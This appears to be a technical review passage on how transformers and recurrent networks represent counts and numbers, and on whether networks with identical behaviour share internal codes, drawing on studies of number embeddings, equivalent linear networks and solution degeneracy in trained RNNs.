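This layer outputs a ratio, which doesn't determine how many responses are still due. The ratio is 1/3 both after two items and one response, when one response is still due, and after 20 items and ten responses, when ten are still due. The current token is a response in both cases, so the network's whole state at that position is the same.

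A recurrent network could not solve the task this way. After one more response, the first sequence should end and the second should not, so the network's hidden state must already differ between the two. The transformer doesn't need different states because it can still access the earlier tokens. At each response it only has to compute whether to stop.

The full task includes a start token, which always appears once and so provides a fixed amount to compare with the items and responses. A transformer trained on the full task could therefore compute an absolute count at each position.

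### Why a running count would need more layers

Grant and colleagues also argue that a two-layer transformer could not have used Up-Down's kind of running count. A cumulative state follows the rule

$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $g$ is the update. The argument makes two main assumptions. The embedding layer provides $s_0$ at position 0, and an attention layer can produce $s_i$ at position $i$ only if the previous layer has already produced $s_{i-1}$. The first layer can then produce $s_1$, the second $s_2$, and so on. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so the other parts of the transformer cannot speed this up.

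The transformer therefore needs at least $t$ layers to compute the state at position $t$. With 20 items, the last response is at position 41, so a running count would need at least 41 layers.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which rules out any way of finding $s_i$ without first finding $s_{i-1}$. But a count can be found without first finding the previous one. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that one attention layer can add up all earlier inputs in parallel. They use this to track whether a sum is odd or even with a single transformer layer.

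They also prove that a transformer can reproduce any finite-state machine with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The transformer combines the effects of neighbouring tokens, then of neighbouring pairs, then of groups of four, and so on. For the matching task, the combined effect of a group is an amount to add or subtract, and six rounds of combining cover 64 tokens. For a large class of machines, the number of layers does not need to grow with sequence length.

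The layer argument is therefore about how a transformer obtains a count. A two-layer transformer cannot update a count one step at a time over a long sequence, but it can have the correct count at every position. An observer might decode that count accurately even though the next step doesn't depend on it.

In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers learned such shortcuts for many kinds of finite-state machine, but the shortcuts generalised poorly to sequence lengths not seen in training. Transformers also did worse than recurrent networks when the training data gave only limited information about the states.

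A transformer can work more like a recurrent network if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back as tokens. Liu and colleagues guided transformers to step-by-step solutions this way. But this method again makes it hard to tell whether a network represents the count or the number of elapsed steps. In the language-model experiments of *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), each counted item adds two tokens to the written trace, so the running count rises with the length of the trace.

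### Similar distances, little transfer

Grant compared GRUs with two-layer transformers trained on the Multi-Object form, using the same three measures as for pairs of GRUs. The hidden states of the two architectures were fairly similar by RSA and CKA, but the MAS score, which depends on behaviour after an exchange, was low.

Both results can be correct. The two networks process the same kinds of sequence and must distinguish items from responses, and large remaining quantities from small ones. The distances between states can therefore be similar in both networks, even if only the GRU uses its latest state to compute the next one.

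But the low MAS score doesn't show that the two networks encode number in different formats. Grant replaced the hidden state at one position, and the experiments above show that such a change has little effect on a transformer, even when the replacement comes from another of its own runs. The MAS score is the lowest of the scores for four directions of exchange, including from the transformer to itself, so it would be low even if a simple rotation could turn the transformer's count at each position into the GRU's.

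A fairer test of format would replace the transformer's state at many positions at once. Grant describes a stepwise version of MAS that does this from the first token up to a chosen point, but applied it to the input embeddings, not to the hidden states compared here.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found a similar gap between decoding and use in transformers that had learned to extract a digit of a number written in a given base. Their mean accuracy was 99.83 per cent over three seeds. Their activity represented quantities from the standard formula for this task, but the networks did not use these quantities along the route that the interventions tested.

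### Periodic features of number tokens

Language models have tokens for numbers, which the matching task lacks, and they learn an embedding for each token. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares these embeddings across architectures trained on identical text.

The four main models were a transformer, an LSTM and two linear recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, all trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The LSTM had 232 million parameters, and the other three had between 316 and 320 million. Each integer from 0 to 999 was a single token.

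A feature of these embeddings is periodic if it repeats at regular intervals as the numbers increase. For example, if one coordinate of the embedding of $n$ is $\cos(2\pi n/10)$, it equals −0.31 for 3, 13 and 23, and 0.31 for 8, 18 and 28. With a second coordinate, $\sin(2\pi n/10)$, the numbers would lie at ten points on a circle, one for each last digit.

To find such patterns, Fu and colleagues took the embeddings $e(n)$ in numerical order and used a Fourier transform to measure their power at each period $T$. For real-valued embeddings, this power is

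$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\lVert \sum_n \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)\, e(n)\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)\, e(n)\Big\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $N$ is 1,000, and the sums run over the numbers from 0 to 999. The ten-position circle produces a peak at $T = 10$. All four models had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did every pretrained language model the researchers examined.

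They then trained linear probes to predict the remainder when $n$ is divided by 2, 5, 10 or another number. They scored the probes with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 at chance and 100 per cent for perfect predictions. The table shows $\kappa$ for the remainder after division by 10. Muon and AdamW are algorithms for adjusting a model's weights during training.

| Model | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
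|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not reported | near chance |

The LSTM's peaks were even more prominent than the transformer's, but its probes stayed near chance for every divisor. An LSTM with four layers instead of 12 did no better.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer unchanged. Adding these connections to the 12-layer LSTM raised $\kappa$ to 85 per cent for division by 2 and 39 per cent for division by 10, though the transformer's $\kappa$ for division by 10 was still much higher. This result and those of the two linear recurrent models show that recurrence itself doesn't prevent a model from learning separable classes.

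A probe's score depends on how the embeddings are arranged as well as on what information they contain. The transformer trained with Muon had a $\kappa$ of 85.4 per cent for division by 10 but only 63.5 per cent for division by 5, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. To predict that remainder, a linear probe has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 into the same class, but these numbers lie on opposite sides of the ten-position circle.

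### A peak without separable classes

Fu and colleagues explain the LSTM's result with a simple construction. Let the embedding of $n$ be a single number that depends on its last digit and on the block of ten it belongs to:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

With $A = 5$, two choices of $B$ give very different arrangements:

| Number | Last digit | Embedding with $B = 0.03$ | Embedding with $B = 50$ |
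|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 10.12 | 210 |
| 43 | 3 | 15.12 | 215 |
| 52 | 2 | 10.15 | 260 |
| 53 | 3 | 15.15 | 265 |

When $B$ is small, all numbers with the same last digit form a narrow band, and a linear probe can separate the ten bands. When $B$ is 50, the embeddings follow ordinary numerical order along a line, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear probe with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, so it can classify at most 10.9 per cent of the 1,000 numbers correctly.

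The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases. The total power at period 10 and its harmonics, which include periods 5 and 2, depends only on how far apart the ten classes' average embeddings are. The second term in the formula shifts every average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect this power, but it spreads out the members of each class, which can make the classes harder for a probe to separate. In the LSTM, variation within the classes obscured the periodic differences between them.

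A linear probe can beat chance even when the embeddings have no power at these periods, although Fu and colleagues claim that none can. For example, if 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2, both classes average 0, so there is no power at period 2. A probe that labels negative values even and positive values odd is still right for four of the six numbers. The claim does hold for logistic regression, the probe in the table, because its best fit ignores the embeddings when the two classes are equally large and have the same average.

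A network needs to learn very little to produce the peaks. The frequencies of numbers in the training text have peaks at the same periods, as one would expect if writers favour round numbers. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn according to these frequencies. A transformer trained on the result still had the peaks, but the accuracy of its probes fell to chance.

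To learn separable classes, the transformer needed information about how numbers are used. $\kappa$ for division by 10 fell from 85.4 to 28.8 per cent when each number sequence came from a different document, so that numbers no longer matched the surrounding words. It was 45.0 per cent when the original numbers stayed in place but could not interact with one another.

Training on arithmetic can also produce separable classes. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and the probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect. When all numbers and answers fitted into single tokens, the probes stayed near chance and the peaks varied with the seed and the training algorithm. With numbers in base 15, the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 were separable, so the periods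 depend on the numeral system.

### Number tokens and running counts

The LSTM's poor embeddings don't conflict with its success at the matching task. The token "7" has the same embedding whenever the model reads it. In the matching task, the first and seventh items can be the same token, so the network must use its hidden state to distinguish them. It can do this without an embedding for any number. Likewise, its embeddings of number tokens don't show what its hidden states contain after it reads those tokens.

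Fu and colleagues came closer to studying a quantity built up over several tokens by testing pretrained transformers and Mamba models on numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. Probes on the middle-layer hidden state at the last token recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

Fu and colleagues consider this a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the whole number, but these three remainders depend only on the last digit, which the last token always contains. The remainder after division by 7 depends on the whole number, and probes for it stayed at chance in every model tested. Fu and colleagues also report that classes remained separable for division by 10,000. This is better evidence that the models carry information across tokens, because that remainder is the last four digits and a token contains at most three.

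## Whether identical behaviour implies identical internal codes

In the Multi-Object form of the matching task, GRUs trained from different seeds can use each other's count. In the Same-Object form, GRUs and LSTMs are about equally accurate, but a rotation isolates the count only in the LSTMs. Networks with the same outputs can therefore have similar or different internal codes, depending on the task, how the network was trained, and what one means by "the same code".

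### A matrix and its inverse

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer the question exactly for a simple kind of network, which has two layers and no nonlinearity:

$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat y = W_2 h = W_2 W_1 x$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h$ the hidden activity and $\hat y$ the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)$$

A network with the weights on the right has hidden activity $Qh$ instead of $h$, but its second layer undoes the change, so the two networks give the same output for every possible input.

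Two networks that behave identically can still differ in their internal similarities. If the columns of $H$ are the hidden activities for a set of inputs, $H^\top H$ contains the inner product of every pair. When an invertible matrix $Q$ transforms the activities to $QH$, these inner products become $H^\top Q^\top Q H$. A rotation or reflection leaves them unchanged because $Q^\top Q = I$, but most invertible matrices do not.

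As an invented example, take two networks that receive the number of items $D$ and the number of responses $R$ and output the number of responses still due, $D - R$. Network A copies its inputs to the hidden layer and subtracts one from the other in the second layer. Network B comes from A by way of

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

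so its hidden units hold $10(D-R)$ and $R$, and its second layer only has to divide the first unit by 10.

| Trial | Output of both networks | Hidden activity in A | Hidden activity in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 items, 1 response | 2 | (3, 1) | (20, 1) |
| 5 items, 3 responses | 2 | (5, 3) | (20, 3) |
| 3 items, 0 responses | 3 | (3, 0) | (30, 0) |

In network A, the state for three items and one response is closer to the state for three items and no responses (a distance of 1.0) than to the state for five items and three responses (2.8). In network B, the corresponding distances are 10.0 and 2.0. Although the two networks compute the same function, network A seems to group trials by set size and network B by the number of responses still due.

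The same cancellation works in a linear recurrent network, $h_{t+1} = U h_t + W x_t$, if $QUQ^{-1}$ replaces $U$, $QW$ replaces $W$, and the readout and starting state change to match. With $\tanh$ at every step, it works exactly only if $Q$ renumbers the units or flips their signs. Nonlinear networks therefore allow fewer changes of this kind, but their internal codes can still differ in other ways without affecting behaviour, such as by including idle units.

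The hidden layer can also carry inputs that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels them. Braun and colleagues used this to give a network almost any hidden code. In one linear network, the hidden activities for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, and the outputs were still optimal. They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its activities for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

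These constructions prove that such networks exist. They don't show that training would ever find one.

### What noise and small weights restore

Equivalent networks can differ in how well they tolerate noise, but not when the noise is in the input. The expected extra error from input noise is proportional to $\lVert W_2 W_1\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the product, and $Q$ cancels in that product. Requiring a network to resist input noise therefore does not constrain its hidden code. Requiring it to generalise does not either, because the error on new inputs also depends only on the product.

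Noise in the weights has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, Braun and colleagues show that the expected extra error is proportional to

$$\lVert W_1 X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$$

plus a constant, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. The first term is there because hidden activity multiplies any noise in the second layer's weights. The second is there because the second layer passes on any noise from the first. A network with one hidden unit shows the trade-off. If both terms equal 1 and $Q$ multiplies the hidden activity by $q$, the sum becomes $q^2 + 1/q^2$. It is 2 for $q = 1$ and 9.1 for $q = 3$, so the scale is no longer free, although the sign still is. With more units, the best solutions all have the same matrix $H^\top H$, and their codes differ only by a rotation or reflection.

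On the three trials in the table, the sum is 55 for network A and about 1,710 for network B. A network reaches the lowest possible value, 8.2, by storing only $D - R$, along a single direction. In this example, resistance to weight noise therefore both sets the scale of the code and removes the number of responses already made, which the output doesn't require.

A preference for small weights, which minimises $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, also fixes the similarities, but generally at different values, because they then also reflect how the inputs are arranged. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore each have a fully determined code and still not match perfectly, if weight noise determined one code and a preference for small weights determined the other.

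Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks. They took digit classifiers trained from eight starting points and rescaled or duplicated units, or added units with no outgoing connections. These changes did not affect the outputs, but the altered networks' error rose faster when noise was added to the weights. An idle unit can affect the output once noise makes its outgoing weights nonzero. This is a reason to expect fewer idle copies of a count in networks that had to tolerate noisy weights, though nobody has tested this on counting networks.

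An observer can misread even a constrained code if one feature accounts for most of the activity. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Biases*, argue that networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, and that this can distort PCA, regression and RSA. Suppose two networks both store a simple feature, such as the phase, and each also stores a different second quantity. If all three quantities are uncorrelated and the simple one has three times the standard deviation of the others, CKA calculated from inner products is 81/82, or about 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, even though the networks share only one of the two quantities each stores.

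### Four levels of agreement

Two networks can "do the same thing" at four levels, which the matching task illustrates.

| Level | The networks agree if | Two matching networks that would not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Tested outputs | they respond alike to the inputs in the test | one that makes 20 responses to 20 items and one that makes 19 |
| Outputs beyond the test | they also respond alike to other inputs | an exact counter and a leaky one that first fails at 21 items |
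| Distinctions | they treat the same histories as different | Up-Down and Up-Up, which also keeps the size of the set |
| Geometry | their states have the same relative positions | one with equal steps and one whose steps shrink |

The minimal-state argument implies that networks that produce the same outputs for all possible inputs must share a minimum set of distinctions. They can still make extra distinctions, as Up-Up does, and the argument doesn't determine the geometry of their states. Two networks can also arrange their states identically but produce different outputs because they read those states out differently.

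The order in which states follow one another is closest to the level of distinctions. Researchers often describe this order using a network's fixed points. Two networks with the same arrangement of fixed points store the same memories and switch between them in the same way, even if the distances between the memories differ.

### The same fixed points in different geometries

The largest comparison of this kind is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 random seeds for every combination of four cell types, two activation functions, three network sizes and four weight-penalty strengths.

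In one task, the network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to keep reporting the last pulse on each. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' geometry using SVCCA, which keeps the principal components that explain about 95 per cent of each network's variation, then finds weighted sums of them that correlate as strongly as possible across two networks. Since any weighted sum is allowed, a change like $Q$ should hardly lower the score unless it alters which components pass the cut-off. The networks still clustered by cell type and activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters.

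The fixed points were much more alike. A typical network had eight stable points, one for each combination of three remembered signs, and unstable points between them that directed the state from one memory to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near every fixed point, recorded where it ended up, and compared the resulting tables of transitions. By this measure, networks of all cell types had reached very similar solutions.

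That agreement is only among networks with the most common number of fixed points. The others, fewer than a tenth of the total, were removed before the comparison. Any correct network must also distinguish eight memories, because the task has eight different outputs to maintain. The informative part of the result is that the networks held these memories at stable points and moved between them in the same way.

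The study also found that a trained and an untrained network of the same type can have more similar geometry than two trained networks of different types. A high similarity score may therefore come from the architecture and have little to do with what the networks learned.

### Accumulation, and solutions that training misses

Another of the three tasks is closer to counting. The network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a signal that selects one of them, and must output the running total of the selected stream at every step. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on this task, with ten seeds at each of four initial weight scales.

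All 40 networks stored the total in the same way. Each had two lines of approximate fixed points, one for each setting of the signal. Input moved the state along a line, and without input the state stayed where it was, so its position could represent the total. A linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly. On this task, ordinary networks therefore shared both their fixed-point structure and, up to a linear map, their geometry.

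Qian and Pehlevan then asked whether other solutions exist. They trained a further network with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, S(R_2^{\perp}, R_1^{\perp})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $R_1^{\perp}$ and $R_2^{\perp}$ are the activities of the ordinary and the new network with the directions that drive their outputs removed. $S$ is the share of the ordinary network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's activity. If the penalty applied to prediction in the other direction, the new network could lower the score by copying the ordinary network's solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

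They repeated the procedure to obtain a second penalised network that differed from both earlier networks. On the accumulation task, the state of each penalised network oscillated around unstable points instead of moving along lines of fixed points, and each network kept the total in a changing pattern of activity. A linear decoder was much worse at identifying which stream the first penalised network was adding up, but a nonlinear decoder could still identify it.

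The results were similar when networks had to remember an angle during a delay. Ordinary networks stored the angle as a position on a ring of fixed points, so the same directions in activity space encoded it throughout the delay. In the first penalised network, the code rotated during the delay, so a linear decoder fitted at one moment would have given the wrong angle later.

The penalised networks did not behave exactly like the ordinary ones. Ordinary networks were usually more accurate under the conditions used in training. But the second penalised network was moderately better at accumulation when the input was very noisy, and the first was better at remembering angles when both the noise and the memory load were high, though worse when the load was low. The study included only two penalised networks per task, so it can't show how common such solutions are. It does show that when 40 out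 of 40 networks reach the same solution, the training procedure may be responsible as well as the task.

### Several solutions to timing tasks

In other tasks, networks reach different solutions without any penalty. *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) begins by demonstrating this in networks with two units and four weights. The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) after ten units of time. Among 10,000 trained networks, some came to rest near the target, some entered a cycle that passed near it, and some went through it and then decayed to zero. All of these solutions are correct at time 10, the only moment the loss measured, but they differ afterwards.

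Even a single linear unit can produce the same output with different weights. If each step multiplies its value by $w$, then $w = 0.9$ and $w = -0.9$ both turn 1 into 0.81 after two steps, but after three steps they give 0.73 and −0.73. A gradual change from one weight to the other would pass through weights that give the wrong two-step result, so the starting weight largely determines which solution training reaches.

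One of Turner and colleagues' larger tasks is a version of the matching task that uses time instead of items. The network receives a "Ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait the same number of steps before producing a "Go" pulse. They trained 400 simple recurrent networks with 20 to 50 units on this task and found that 93 per cent of the networks used one of four types of solution.

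Two of the networks solve the task in very different ways. In one, the state follows the same path during both intervals. This path leads to the Go pulse, and the Set pulse returns the state to an earlier point on it. In the other, the state follows an almost circular path until the Set pulse sends it to a separate region.

The two networks give the same outputs within the trained range, but they behave differently when the wait is longer. If the Set pulse comes too late, the first network reaches the end of its path and produces a Go pulse before the Set pulse arrives. The second network's path is a closed cycle, so the network keeps returning to the same states and cannot distinguish two long waits that differ by a whole cycle.

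Turner and colleagues sorted all 400 networks by reducing each one to a small graph. They merged states that had the same output and the same relation to past and future inputs. The minimal-state argument groups states in a similar way but doesn't consider past inputs. The four main types are types of graph, so networks of different types differ in the distinctions they make, not only in their geometry. Activity recorded within the trained range predicted a network's type better than chance, but not perfectly. The predictions often confused two types that differed only in what happened after the Go pulse, when the trial was already over.

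The solution also depended on the type of cell. The most common solution among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 simple networks, while others appeared in simple networks, GRUs and LSTMs.

Turner and colleagues found the same kind of variety in a magnitude task. The network receives two pulses of different sizes, between 2 and 10, with a delay between them, and must indicate which was larger. Some networks stored the first size as an almost stationary state. Others stored it as a cycle, with a different cycle for each size. These networks still compared the pulses correctly, even though the second pulse could arrive at any point in the cycle. When the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training, the output of a cycling network began to oscillate.

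Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, also report different dynamics in networks that solve the same task, such as repeating a pulse after a fixed delay. Sometimes only part of the solution varies. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. The slowest rhythm had its own population of units in every network, but how the other three rhythms shared units differed between networks.

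### What makes networks more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what determines whether a task leads to one solution or several. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, they trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 networks for each condition. The tasks included comparing two pulses and path integration, in which a network adds up its movements to track its position.

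They measured three kinds of variation among the 50 networks:

- For behaviour, they doubled the delay or the length of the trial and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For dynamics, they fitted to each network a matrix $A$ that predicts the next state from recent ones, and averaged the distance $\min_C \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\rVert$ over all pairs, where $C$ is a rotation or reflection.
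- For weights, they measured the difference between recurrent weight matrices after matching up the units as well as possible.

| As this increases | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | falls | rises | falls |
| Feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Size of the network | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalty for complex weights | falls | falls | falls |

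"Feature learning" is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it starts with. The penalties favour weight matrices that have many zeros or low rank. Their effect is in the same direction as in the theory of Braun and colleagues, where a preference for small weights removes much of the freedom in the hidden code.

Size has this effect only if the strength of feature learning stays the same. In ordinary training, wider networks tend to rely more on their initial features, which can make their dynamics less alike. Grant and colleagues found that wider matching networks tended to have a more separable count, but they did not control for the strength of feature learning.

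Limits in the measures affect how the table can be read. The behavioural measure treats two networks as identical if they miss the correct answer by the same amount in opposite directions, because it compares only the size of their errors. The measure of dynamics depends partly on geometry, because $C$ has to be a rotation or reflection. Two linear networks with recurrent matrices $U$ and $QUQ^{-1}$ can therefore give the same outputs and still have a distance above zero.

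The networks became more similar but did not become the same. Huang and colleagues split the activity of a single network into two halves and measured the distance between them. The distances between different networks were, on average, about ten times the distance between the halves. SVCCA, which compares states without regard to their order in time, did not show the same consistent trends as the measure of dynamics.

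The row for feature learning shows that similarity at one level does not guarantee similarity at another. Networks that reshaped their features more had more similar dynamics on the training task, but their errors on longer trials varied more. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks fitted the training conditions too closely.

### One solution or many

Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that fixed-point structure often appears universal, while Turner and colleagues conclude that networks find qualitatively different solutions. Turner and colleagues describe the two results as only superficially opposite. The groups agree about the main solution to the one task they both studied, which has two noisy streams, and Turner and colleagues found variation in degree but not in kind on that task.

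Part of the remaining conflict arises because studies compare different properties of the networks. The evidence for universality concerns the arrangement of fixed points, and the same study found that geometry varied widely. Much of the evidence for variety comes from inputs outside the trained range, which the comparison of fixed points did not test. Networks with the same arrangement of fixed points can still respond differently to an unusually long trial.

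The tasks also differ in a way that levels don't explain. Turner and colleagues conjecture that solutions converge when a task requires an informative output at every step, as a running total does, and diverge when it requires one only at the end. An experiment by Huang and colleagues is consistent with this. When networks had to report the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign, their dynamics became more alike and they developed additional lines of fixed points. But the change also added an output channel and increased memory demands, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

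It is less clear whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions. Huang and colleagues present their results as support for the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins, which holds that they do. As tasks got harder, the dynamics they measured became more alike across networks, but the weights became less alike. They also made tasks harder mostly by adding copies of the same problem, longer delays or more outputs. A task can also be complex because it allows several algorithms, and Turner and colleagues point out that this kind of complexity could increase the number of solutions. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with qualitatively distinct solutions to future work.

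The matching task has features of both groups. During the demonstration, the correct prediction depends on the count, but only slightly at first. During the responses, the network only has to predict whether the sequence ends now, so its output does not indicate how many responses remain. In this respect the task resembles reproducing an interval, for which Turner and colleagues found several solutions.

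In the Same-Object form, the GRU that starts again at the trigger suggests that the same behaviour may arise from several internal codes here too. In the Multi-Object form, networks trained from different seeds all seem to have a usable count, but they were compared only within the trained range. A simple further test would be to use sets of more than 20 items, which could distinguish an exact counter from a leaky one.
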